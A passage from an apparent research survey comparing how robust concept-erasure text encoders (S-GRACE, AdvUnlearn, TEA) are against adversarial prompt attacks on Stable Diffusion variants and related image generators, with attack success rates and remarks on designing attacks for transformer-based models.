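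A robust text encoder can also work in other models that share the same architecture. The S-GRACE encoder, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, lowered the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk on two customised models, from 90.14% to 43.97% on DreamShaper and from 83.10% to 23.24% on Protogen. With AdvUnlearn's encoder, the ASR was 61.27% on DreamShaper and 42.96% on Protogen. Both models descend from the Stable Diffusion 1 family, so these results are limited evidence about newer designs.

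On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, *TEA* had the lowest ASR of the three erasure methods compared, 7.49% against about 25% for each of the others, but its FID and CLIP score were somewhat worse. A low ASR was easier to reach on this model, because the same prompt sets succeeded against the unmodified version only 42.79% of the time, compared with 92.58% for version 1.4. *TEA* left about 17% of the original rate on version 3.5 and about 1% on version 1.4. Its encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also lowered the ASR on FLUX.1-dev without further training.

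None of the defences discussed here that optimise an inner attack has published results on a transformer-based generator. An inner attack for such a generator would need a new design. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, encodes the prompt with T5 as well as CLIP, so a learned CLIP token embedding would control only part of the text input. The designer would have to decide whether to perturb the encoders separately or together, and how to set a budget for embeddings of different lengths.
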